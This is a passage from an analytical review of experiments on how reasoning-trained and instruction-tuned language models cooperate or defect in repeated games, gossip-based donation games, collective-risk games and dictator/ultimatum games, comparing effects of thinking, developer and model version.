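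Their written explanations suggest that they were reciprocating. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that one defection "signals that I will not tolerate exploitation". When de Melo and colleagues looked for the simple rule that best fitted each model's moves, the newer models mostly fitted tit-for-tat (copying the partner's last move) against extortionists and constant cooperation with generous partners, except where the partner had a bad reputation. Tit-for-tat is a rule about how to treat others, and against an extortionist it earns less than giving in, though it is a sensible policy towards a stranger whose strategy is unknown.

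Some of the difference between generations may also come from asking the newer models to explain their moves. They had to explain every move, while the older models did so only in a few separate runs, which de Melo and colleagues excluded from the main results because asking for explanations can change behaviour. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, having GPT-4o write out a few steps changed most of its choices.

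### Reactions to faces

The models also saw the partner's face, which had no effect on points. Cooperative partners looked joyful after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. Competitive partners looked joyful after exploiting the model and regretful after mutual cooperation, as though they had missed a chance to exploit it. The images had no captions, so the models had to interpret the expressions themselves.

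The older models cooperated 54.6 per cent of the time when their partner had a friendly face and 43.6 per cent when it had a competitive one. Across the newer models, the faces had no reliable overall effect on choices, and only Gemini 3 showed a small effect. These models could still interpret the faces, which changed the models' estimates of how likely the partner was to cooperate next.

De Melo and colleagues suggest that the newer models give a weak cue less weight when a stronger one is available, so a partner's expression adds little once the partner has cooperated ten times in a row. The face could still matter when the evidence conflicted. With generous partners who had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated in five of ten final rounds when the face was cooperative and in none when it was competitive. Giving expressions less weight fits the incentive view fairly well, since a partner's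 past moves predict future points better than a picture does.

### A game in which cooperating always pays

The clearest test in the study is a variant called the *harmony game*. Two cooperators get 8 points each, and two defectors get 3 each. If only one player cooperates, both get 7. Cooperating is the dominant strategy because it earns 8 points instead of 7 if the partner cooperates, and 7 instead of 3 if the partner defects. Reputation, past behaviour and facial expressions are therefore irrelevant to the choice.

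The older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's explanation for defecting against a competitive partner after a round of mutual defection was that this was "likely safer", but it guaranteed a lower score. Claude 3.5's explanation was that defecting would earn it at least 7 points, but it would earn only 3 if the partner also defected. Both models played as they might have in a prisoner's dilemma.

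The newer models cooperated in every round of every condition. GPT-5.2 compared the payoffs for each of the partner's possible moves and concluded that cooperating was better either way. If reasoning simply made models less cooperative, cooperation should have fallen here too.

De Melo and colleagues ran the harmony game only once per condition with each newer model, and five times with each older one. But each run lasts twenty rounds, and a model that never defects in 360 rounds does not do so by luck. The request for explanations is also less of a worry here, because the paper quotes explanations from the older models in this game too.

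But trained reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this result. De Melo and colleagues also tested six open-weight models, including Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and a Qwen 3.5 model with thinking, and none reached full cooperation in the harmony game. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Some may also have misread the pictures that all the models were shown, but a player who understands the payoffs can ignore the pictures. The result seems to depend on whether a model works out the payoffs correctly, which a long chain of thought makes more likely but doesn't ensure. The three leading models also cooperated almost perfectly with their thinking effort turned down, so the amount of thinking during the game may not explain the difference.

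### The last round

In round twenty, the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 7 points instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 if the partner defects. A player who cares only about its own points should therefore cooperate with a generous partner through round nineteen and then defect. The table gives the number of final rounds in which each model cooperated with a generous partner.

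| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5: 351 of 351 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 90 of 90 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 257 of 351 | Gemini 3 Flash: 55 of 90 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 252 of 351 | GPT-5.2: 0 of 90 |

GPT-5.2 did what the payoffs reward. It defected even against partners it had just rated very likely to cooperate, so it wasn't defecting to protect itself. GPT-4o cooperated in 72 per cent of these rounds, and most of its defections were against partners with a bad reputation.

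Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the opposite and gave up at least one point, and usually two, every time. Gemini 3 was in between. Its choices depended on reputation and expression, neither of which affects which move pays more in a final round. It cooperated in 26 of 30 final rounds with partners of good reputation and 9 of 30 with partners of bad reputation. (People cooperated in 52 per cent of final rounds with generous partners.)

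Three models with similar overall cooperation rates, all with thinking turned up, respond differently to the same incentive. All three cooperated in the harmony game, where cooperating is the dominant strategy. In the final round, where the dominant strategy is to take points from the partner, only GPT-5.2 always did so when the partner had behaved well.

### How gossip makes cooperation pay

In de Melo's experiment, a model could protect its future earnings because it kept meeting the same partner. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the repeated meetings with reputation.

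Nine copies of a model play a *donation game*. In each encounter, one agent can give up 1 point so that another gains 5. The agents take turns as donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice, so a recipient can never return the favor. Without gossip, nobody else learns what the donor did, so giving brings the donor no benefit and a self-interested donor should refuse.

With gossip, the recipient posts a public message about the donor, and later donors can read it before deciding whether to help. Suppose that everyone refuses to help an agent with a record of refusing. A donor who gives now pays 1, can expect 5 in its next turn as recipient, then pays 1 again, and so on. What this is worth depends on the *discount factor*, written γ, which is the weight a player puts on a point one round later compared with a point now. The value of continuing to give is

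*−1 + 5γ − γ² + 5γ³ − … = (5γ − 1) / (1 − γ²)*

and refusing is worth zero, because nobody will help the refuser again. Giving is therefore worthwhile when γ is above 0.2. At 0.5 it is worth 2 points, and at 0.1 it loses half a point. If the agents know which round is the last, backward induction applies and gossip can't sustain giving at all.

A model that follows the payoffs should give nothing in the first three columns of the table below, but it can profit from giving in the last two. Each figure is the percentage of decisions in which the donor gave, averaged over five runs. The games are open-ended in every column except the second, and γ is 0.99 in the first two columns.

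| Model | No gossip | Gossip, known end | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 2 | 1 | 97 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0 | 0 | 27 | 90 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 54 | 24 | 1 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 50 | 62 | 60 |
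| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 52 | 65 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 4 | 36 | 69 |

The first two rows match the theory closely. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave nothing when the future counted for little and gave every time when it counted for a lot. In its explanations, it mentions the discount factor and weighs the point saved against the help it would lose later. GPT-4o mini gave almost every time when there was gossip, even at a discount factor of 0.1 or when the game was close to ending. It would look like the ideal cooperator in a test with only one version of the game.

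Zhu and colleagues label Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, but both are instruction-tuned versions without a separate thinking stage. Reclassifying them as instruction-tuned sharpens the contrast between the two groups, because the two remaining reasoning models fit the theory best.

In the most controlled comparison, DeepSeek-V3.1 followed the incentives fairly well without thinking and somewhat more closely with it. In both settings, it gave nothing when there was no gossip or the game had a known end, and nearly always gave when the future mattered a lot. The settings differed mainly at a discount factor of 0.1, where the model without thinking gave in 27 per cent of cases although the incentives didn't favour giving. In a second game, where both players choose at once as in a prisoner's dilemma, gossip brought cooperation to 100 per cent with thinking and 68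 per cent without.

The prompts also help the models considerably. They tell every agent that it is self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that it should consider whether deviating would improve its total payoff. The main runs add advice on how to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. When the researchers removed that advice, o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking both gave every time at the highest discount factor. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Zhu and colleagues use as an example of a chat model that misses the value of reputation, also improved. Its rate of giving rose from 60 to 91 per cent, so the prompt caused at least some of its earlier low rate.

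They also built a small market with six sellers and six buyers, in which a seller can supply high-quality goods at a cost of 1 or low-quality goods at no cost. When DeepSeek ran the sellers with thinking, public reviews raised the share of high-quality choices from 11 to 99 per cent. Without thinking, the share rose from 17 to 71 per cent. The reasoning model o4-mini, however, cooperated against its own interest. Without reviews, its sellers chose high quality 82 per cent of the time, even though low quality would have earned them more and no buyer would ever return. GPT-4o mini, which is not a reasoning model, never chose high quality without reviews.

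### Claude and o1

Claude models provide the strongest counterexamples. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated in more than nine out of ten of Li and Shirado's one-round dilemmas. Their prompt didn't rule out later rounds, so a defender of the incentive view could reply that Claude cooperated in case there were more. But in an experiment by de Melo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with every generous partner even in round twenty, the last. The model had been told how many rounds there were, and the instructions tied points to tickets for a cash lottery.

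The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did exploit the final period in a pilot experiment by Downes and colleagues. Groups of four agents drew supplies from a shared stock over eight periods. In the version where supplies didn't carry over between periods, the model took about 18 units more in the last period than it averaged in the middle periods.

The two results may be compatible. Emptying a shared stock in the last period hurts nobody, because nobody will need it again, whereas defecting in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma takes three points from the partner. A model that counted the partner's points as well as its own would empty the stock but still cooperate in the last round. Claude would then be responding to its partner's payoffs as well as its own. This explanation rests on comparing two very different experiments, and nobody has tested it directly. It would also mean that reasoning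 helps a model pursue whatever it already values, which is a weaker claim than the original prediction.

o1 poses a different problem, since all-o1 groups earned little even over ten rounds, when cooperation could have paid. This doesn't show that any single o1 agent ignored its incentives. If the other three players keep their points whatever happens, keeping them is also the best choice for the fourth. Repeated games often have a stable outcome in which everyone cooperates and another in which nobody does, and Zhu and colleagues point out that universal refusal remains an equilibrium even with gossip. "Follow the incentives" doesn't tell a player which of the two to aim for. Their prompts directed the agents to value the long run, and the reasoning models settled on cooperation. Li and Shirado's prompt gave no such direction.

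The o1-mini groups studied by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this view, because punishment there could leave even a selfish agent worse off for free riding. o1-mini is an early, small reasoning model, so it may have failed to work out the incentives rather than disregarded them.

### Cooperating without responding to incentives

A model can cooperate often without responding to what cooperation achieves. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a *collective-risk game*. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a known probability that all six lose everything.

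An equal share of the target is 20 units. If everyone pays that, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the risk of disaster, for an average of 40(1 − *p*). The two payoffs are equal when *p* is one half. Below that, the group does best on average by paying nothing, and at zero risk a contribution only lowers the contributor's payoff. Above one half, the group does best on average by paying exactly 120 in total.

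The study used the non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20. The list of models gives no thinking setting for the other three, and Huynh and colleagues didn't compare any model with thinking on and off, so the study can't measure the effect of reasoning. It does show how little we can learn from a cooperation rate. The table gives the average contribution per player over a whole game. For the last three columns, the prompt stated that only the player's own final cash mattered.

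| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk, averaged | Own payoff stated: no risk | Own payoff stated: 10% risk | Own payoff stated: 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

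Under the ordinary prompt, four of the five models paid even when there was no disaster to prevent. All except Grok paid about the same at every positive level of risk. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at 90 per cent risk and none did at 10 per cent.

Extreme caution could explain why a model would contribute 20 units to avoid a 10 per cent risk, but not why it would contribute when there is no risk. Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain this either. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which strategy had the higher average payoff, every model except Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 was usually right and changed its answer with the risk, but its contributions did not change.

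Stating the player's goal reduced zero-risk contributions to almost nothing for Claude and Gemini, while neutral wording without a stated goal had little effect. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from contributing little at low risk to contributing a full share at high risk. Every prompt in the gossip experiment states the goal, so some of the close fit between reasoning models and theory there may depend on the models having been told what to maximise.

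Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted players who never contributed, so the target soon became impossible to reach. After that point, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20, the two versions known to lack reasoning, still contributed another 12.1 and 11.1 units per game, while the other three models contributed between 0 and 0.2. This evidence about reasoning is indirect, since the models also come from different developers. The prompt didn't display the running total either, so part of the waste may be due to poor arithmetic.

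## The view that the developer and the model version matter more than reasoning

On a third view, a model's treatment of others depends mostly on who trained it and when, because each developer has its own preference data and rules of conduct and changes them from one release to the next. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both reason before they answer, but in the last round with a generous partner, one always cooperated and the other never did. If this view is right, turning thinking on should change cooperation less than switching to another developer's model or to the same developer's next version.

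### Twenty-five models in the same games

The main evidence comes from Affonso, who ran 38 games on 25 models from seven developers and recorded 826,990 decisions. Ten of the games measure cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and three other group problems, such as one in which diners split a restaurant bill equally regardless of what each ordered. The rest cover trust, fairness, bargaining, risk, auctions, coordination (where players gain by matching each other's choices) and strategic depth. In one strategic-depth game, the *beauty contest*, players pick a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins, so each player has to work out how far ahead the others are thinking.

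Models played the competitive and coordination games similarly but differed much more in how much they cooperated. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For cooperation it was about 0.52, based on the model averages in the supplement. These averages ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano (95 per cent interval 1.0 to 1.9) to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 (63.8 to 79.3). The most cooperative models demanded about as much as the others in bargaining games, so they were not more yielding in general.

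Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of this variation than size, generation or reasoning does. But the table cited for the claim contains only developer averages, with no test of variance, and some of the averages don't match the figures for individual models. For example, Anthropic's six models average 60.2 per cent, not the 55.2 printed there. In a rough check using the individual figures, the developer accounts for about 36 per cent of the variance in cooperation among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Affonso's "thinking" label accounts for about 1 per cent across all 25 models, though only three carry it. So the developer predicts cooperation better than the reasoning label, but nearly two thirds of the variance is between models from the same company.

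Much of the developer effect also comes from one developer, Anthropic. Affonso compared the wording of the reasons that models gave for their choices, and found that models from different developers differed on average 1.33 times as much as models from the same one. Without Anthropic, the ratio is 1.0, so models from the same developer are no more alike in how they explain themselves than models from different developers. Anthropic's models mentioned fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as the others. Affonso suspects that the cause is the company's "constitutional" training, which uses a written set of principles, but acknowledges that the data can't establish this.

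The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven earlier tournaments in which researchers from King's College London and Oxford also found clear differences between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. Their prompts gave the probability that the game would end, whereas Affonso's gave the number of rounds, so the differences don't depend on a fixed ending.

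### Turning thinking on

Three pairs in Affonso's study differ in thinking. The last two columns give the cooperation rate in rounds after a partner cooperated and in rounds after a partner defected.

| Model | Cooperation, % (95% interval) | After cooperation, % | After defection, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off | 39.8 (36.5–43.1) | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on | 39.3 (36.0–42.6) | 67.9 | 3.7 |
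| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 28.5 (26.0–31.0) | 54.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 26.5 (24.1–28.9) | 50.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.0 (27.8–34.3) | 54.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6 (33.5–39.8) | 50.7 | 22.8 |

The Claude and Gemini differences are small enough to be chance. Each setting had more than 500 games, enough to rule out a large effect. For Haiku, a drop of more than about five points is unlikely. By contrast, in Li and Shirado's one-round games, Qwen3 made 100 cooperative choices with thinking off and none with it on.

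In the DeepSeek pair, by contrast, the reasoning model R1 cooperated more than V3, and the gap of 5.6 points is larger than chance would usually produce. But R1 cooperated slightly less than V3 after a partner had cooperated. Most of its extra cooperation came after a partner had defected, when it was more than twice as likely as V3 to cooperate. A partner who notices this generosity can exploit it. The pattern also fits poorly with the incentive view, which predicts that a reasoning model will respond more sharply to its partner's behavior.

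Thinking did raise strategic-depth scores in all three pairs, so these models reasoned better about what others would do without becoming reliably more or less cooperative.

The comparison may understate the effect of reasoning because models without a thinking mode often wrote out reasons in their replies. Affonso collected 545,691 passages of at least 30 characters explaining a choice, covering about two thirds of all decisions. Written steps alone had changed GPT-4o's choices, so if Haiku was already weighing the payoffs in its replies with thinking off, turning thinking on would have had less effect.

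The label is also unreliable. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Nano and the three Gemini 3 models as non-thinking, but these models reason by default, and the paper describes no setting that turned this off. Moving them to the reasoning group gives that group a range of 1.5 to 56.8 per cent, including the two least cooperative models in the study and two of the six most cooperative. This regrouping supports the third view more than the original labels did, since reasoning models alone cover most of the study's range.

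### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

Affonso reports that cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's models and rose across Google's. These trends are easier to judge when each row compares models of similar size.

| Model line | Earliest version, % | Next version, % | Latest version, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Mini | GPT-4o: 50.3 (47.1–53.4) | GPT-4.1: 38.5 (34.9–42.0) | GPT-5: 6.3 (5.3–7.4) |
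| OpenAI Nano | GPT-4.1: 15.1 (13.0–17.1) | GPT-5: 1.5 (1.0–1.9) | – |
| OpenAI larger models | GPT-4.1: 53.7 (45.2–62.2) | GPT-5.3: 23.0 (17.0–29.0) | GPT-5.4: 48.4 (39.8–57.0) |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0: 8.3 (7.6–9.1) | Gemini 2.5: 28.5 (26.0–31.0) | Gemini 3: 56.8 (53.8–59.7) |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3: 56.2 (47.3–65.1) | Gemini 3.1: 35.7 (25.6–45.9) | – |

Among the small models, OpenAI's Mini and Nano lines became less cooperative when they gained trained reasoning with GPT-5, while Google's Flash line became more cooperative when Gemini 3 made reasoning the default. If reasoning had a general effect on cooperation, both developers' models would have moved in the same direction.

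Neither trend holds for the larger models. GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. These changes between neighbouring versions are several times larger than any change between a thinking model and its counterpart. Extending the trend from earlier versions would not have predicted the next version's cooperation.

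Affonso's headline figure for OpenAI, a 33-fold fall in cooperation, comes from comparing GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Between the two Mini models, the fall is eightfold. Affonso also warns that a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. That can't be right, because defection would rise from about 50 to 94 per cent, which is roughly double.

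Model size may explain some of the apparent developer effect. The three GPT-4.1 models belong to one generation and have no thinking mode, and their cooperation rates rise with size, from 15.1 to 38.5 to 53.7 per cent. *LLMs play prisoner's dilemma*, a forum post about a tournament of more than 100 models, also reports that larger models in a series defect less. Five of Affonso's eight OpenAI models are Minis or Nanos, but only two of the six Anthropic models are from the small Haiku tier, so comparing company averages partly means comparing small models with large ones.

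### Who the models played

Affonso had sixteen mostly cheaper models play one another and scripted strategies, with five trials planned for each combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models played only the scripted strategies, once per combination.

That affects the gap of about 30 points between Anthropic's frontier models and its Haiku models, which Affonso attributes to training or capability. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6's partner had just cooperated 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Haiku 4.5's. If Opus had met Haiku's mix of moves and kept responding at its own rates, it would have cooperated in about 49 per cent of those rounds, compared with Haiku's 37. The gap would then be about 12 points instead of 32. This adjustment probably removes too much of the gap, because a model's own cooperation leads some of its partners to cooperate. For instance,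 a script that copies the other player's last move would cooperate more with Opus than with Haiku because Opus cooperates more.

Differences between opponents can't explain the most extreme cooperation rates. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 2.1 per cent of rounds after a partner had cooperated, compared with 92.8 per cent for Opus 4.6. The nine frontier models faced the same kinds of scripted opponent, yet Anthropic's four cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent of the time, while the five from OpenAI and Google ranged from 23.0 to 56.2 per cent. Single trials make each figure imprecise, and the number of completed cooperation games varied from 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90 for Sonnet 4.6. Even so, the lowest Anthropic interval starts at 62.3 per cent, just above the top of GPT-4.1's, at 62.2 per cent.

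### Three ways to end a game

Affonso told the models in the prompts that the game would last ten rounds, and they responded to the approaching end in three ways. Some kept cooperating. Opus 4.6 cooperated in 55.6 per cent of ninth rounds and 56.9 per cent of tenth rounds, and Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 stayed above 56 per cent. Others cooperated until the last round, when they could no longer be punished for defecting. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate, for example, fell from 54.1 per cent in round nine to zero in round ten. Others hardly cooperated at all, such as GPT-5 Nano, whose rate never exceeded 2.7 per cent.

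These patterns don't separate reasoning models from other models. GPT-4.1 has no thinking mode, yet its cooperation rate dropped from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent in the last round, much like Gemini 3 Pro's. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another model without trained reasoning, defected nearly throughout, as GPT-5 Nano did. So an instruction-tuned model can stop cooperating exactly when the incentive to cooperate disappears, without a long chain of thought.

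Models from the same developer also do not always behave alike. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent, unlike the three other frontier Claude models. The Gemini 3 result depends on the setting. Affonso reports that all Gemini 3 models defect in the final round, but in the game run by de Melo and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash often cooperated with generous partners at the end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating in both experiments.

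### One model, three cooperation rates

In Li and Shirado's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of 100 one-round prisoner's dilemmas and in all 100 public goods games. In Affonso's, it cooperated 8.3 per cent of the time, the third-lowest rate of the 25 models. In De Melo and colleagues' study, its cooperation rate over twenty rounds was between GPT-4o's 42.9 per cent and Claude 3.5's 56.8 per cent.

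Affonso's figure averages ten games, and the published tables don't report the prisoner's dilemma separately. But the mix of games can't explain the gap. Four of the ten games are prisoner's dilemmas. If they made up at least 40 per cent of the trials, the model cooperated in at most about 21 per cent of prisoner's dilemma trials, even if it never cooperated in the other games.

The order of the options may explain part of the difference between the studies. A bias towards the first option could have raised cooperation in Li and Shirado's games, but Affonso shuffled the options, so the same bias would produce cooperation only half the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated far less often than that, so it must have favoured defection when the options were shuffled.

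The opponents' behaviour explains little of the low cooperation rate, because the model cooperated in only 12.8 per cent of first rounds, before any opponent had moved. The announced ending also seems insufficient to explain it. It could have encouraged defection from the start, but the same model cooperated about half the time when de Melo and colleagues announced an ending too. The payoffs don't reward cooperation less either. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains each player two fifths of the difference between the best and worst possible results in Affonso's standard version, compared with a third in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma.

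That leaves the wording as the most likely explanation for the rest. In Li and Shirado's prompt, the model chooses whether to "Give 100 points to your partner" or keep them. Affonso's prompt lists how many points each combination of letters earns. Training on human approval presumably rewards kindness when a model can recognise it, and kindness is easier to recognise in giving points than in choosing J over F. But neither study tested this by changing only the wording.

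Affonso's setup doesn't lower every model's cooperation, because the DeepSeek models cooperated more in it than in Li and Shirado's one-round dilemmas. V3 went from seldom cooperating to cooperating 31.0 per cent of the time, and R1 went from never cooperating to 36.6 per cent. Repeated play might explain R1's rise, but its cooperation stayed flat over the ten rounds, and a model that was cooperating for the sake of later rounds should have stopped by the last round.

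These reversals weaken the claim that instruction-tuned models are cooperative by default. In Affonso's study, cooperation rates for models without trained reasoning range from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 53.7 per cent for GPT-4.1. Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly everything to the common pot in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where its group could reward and punish. In Affonso's study it cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time, and more often after a partner had defected (22.2 per cent) than after one had cooperated (14.3 per cent). The narrower claim that many instruction-tuned models cooperate when the prompt describes a gift or a shared project still holds. If reasoning makes a model focus on the payoffs instead of that description, it will lower cooperation most in prompts like Li and Shirado's, and less in prompts like Affonso's, where there is less cooperation to remove.

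Models also differ in how much wording affects them. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), the prompt describes how similar a model's co-player is to it. When the researchers described differences instead of similarities, Gemini and GPT hardly changed, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma stopped cooperating altogether unless the co-player was 0 per cent different. Google makes both Gemini and Gemma, so one could not have predicted this difference from the developer. Za, Panos and Cuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. After testing a model on five to ten scenarios, they could explain about half the variance in its choices in the remaining scenarios.

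### Dividing rupees

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, provide a check using different games and a different prompt. They adapted a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in north-east India, where people made ultimatum offers from sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees. Ten models made offers from the same sums and also played a dictator version, 150 times in each condition. The table gives the average share offered across those sums. The paper calls two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but the identifiers it lists belong to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

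| Player | Dictator game, % given | Ultimatum game, % offered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 28 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 20 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 37 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 2 |
| Human participants | – | 19 |

R1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reason by default, although Polachek and colleagues describe R1 as the only one of their ten models that produces a chain of thought before it answers. R1 gave almost nothing, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most generous ultimatum offers in the study. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which has no trained reasoning, offered even less than R1. Whether a model reasons is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will offer.

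Reasoning training somewhat better predicts whether a model responds to the threat of refusal. A proposer in the ultimatum game has a reason to offer more than a dictator gives, because the other player can refuse. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 all offered more, as did Opus 4.5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 and GPT-4o offered less when the other player could refuse, which makes no strategic sense. This fits the view that reasoning helps models follow incentives, although Kimi K1.5, which is also reasoning-trained, lowered its offer even more.

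The results count more strongly against the idea that each developer's models share a stable character. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate in Affonso's games (69.0 and 70.4 per cent), but here one gave away 39 per cent as dictator and the other 4 per cent. Affonso also found that Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent in the ultimatum game and that OpenAI's newest models offered less, but in the rupee experiment GPT-5 offered more than either Claude model.

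The prompt probably contributed to this. It follows the Indian experiment in including advice to the proposer that offering the minimum is the way to leave with the most money. It also opens with a request to respond as if human. One printed chain of thought from R1 goes back and forth between the advice and the request, includes the line "the experiment is nudging me towards offering 1", and ends with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. A low offer may therefore reflect obedience to the advice as much as selfishness.

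When Polachek and colleagues repeated the request to respond as a human near the end of the ultimatum game prompt, Kimi's offers rose by about 30 percentage points and Opus 4.5's by about 21, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by about 7. The size of the stake also affected the models' offers, but rarely in the way it affected people's, which fell steadily from 24 per cent of the smallest stake to 12 per cent of 20,000 rupees. In the dictator game, GPT-5 gave away 46 per cent of 20 rupees, 13 per cent of 2,000 and 47 per cent of 200,000, a stake the researchers added for the models.

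## Whether the thinking or the training causes the difference

In Li and Shirado's tests, thinking ended Qwen3-30B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Affonso's tests, it made almost no difference to how Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved. Thinking can change how a model treats others, but whether it does must depend on other factors.

There are at least four explanations for why a reasoning-trained model might behave differently, and more than one could be true of the same model. It may work out the dominant strategy while it thinks. Reinforcement learning may have taught it to look for a score and maximise it, a tendency that would remain in the weights even when the model doesn't think before choosing. It may recognise a textbook game and recall the textbook answer, which for a one-round prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Or the difference may come from the new training data, preference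 ratings and safety tuning that also arrive with each release, rather than from reasoning.

| Explanation | Thinking turned off | Same game, unfamiliar labels | Cooperating pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out the best move while thinking | Behaves like an instruction-tuned model again | Little change while thinking is on | Cooperates while thinking is on |
| Learned to seek a score | Still pursues points | Little change | Cooperates |
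| Recognises a textbook game | Little change | Large change | May defect if the game resembles a prisoner's dilemma |
| Other changes between versions | Little change | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

If cooperation returns with thinking turned off, the thinking probably caused the drop. If cooperation stays low, any of the other three explanations could still be right, and telling them apart requires changing the game, for example by using new labels or payoffs.

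### What each comparison can establish

Prompting an instruction-tuned model to write out steps is a true experiment, because the researcher decides which runs get the prompt and the weights stay the same. Li and Shirado's results with GPT-4o therefore show that written steps can cause a model to keep its points. They can't show what reinforcement learning does, because the weights didn't change.

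Turning thinking on and off is equally good evidence about the effect of thinking, but only in a model that has already had reasoning training. If that training had made the model defect by default, thinking would change nothing and the study would find no effect of reasoning. Haiku 4.5 cooperated about as often in both settings, so either thinking made no difference or training had already made it behave the same way in both. Qwen3's result is easier to interpret. It cooperated in all 100 prisoner's dilemmas with thinking off, so its training had not given it a general habit of pursuing points. A developer may also train the model on different examples for each setting, in which case the switch changes more than the amount of thinking.

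Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 comes closer to isolating the effect of training, because both started from the same pretrained base. But DeepSeek tuned V3 partly on answers from an early R1 model, so V3, the "non-reasoning" model, had probably picked up some of the effects of reasoning training. That might be why V3 defected in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The results are also inconsistent, since R1 cooperated less than V3 in those games but more than V3 in Affonso's.

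Comparing model generations is the weakest method. Cooperation fell sharply from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though both reason by default, so a gap between an older and a newer model may have nothing to do with reasoning.

Despite their wording, some papers don't compare reasoning-trained models with instruction-tuned ones. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* tests Qwen2.5-7B, which it labels "high reasoning capability", and Llama3-8B, which it labels as strong on instruction-following and intuition, in a game where a group must contribute for some time before anyone gets a return. Qwen drifted towards free riding and its groups stagnated, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. The paper concludes that highly rational agents can fail in such dilemmas.

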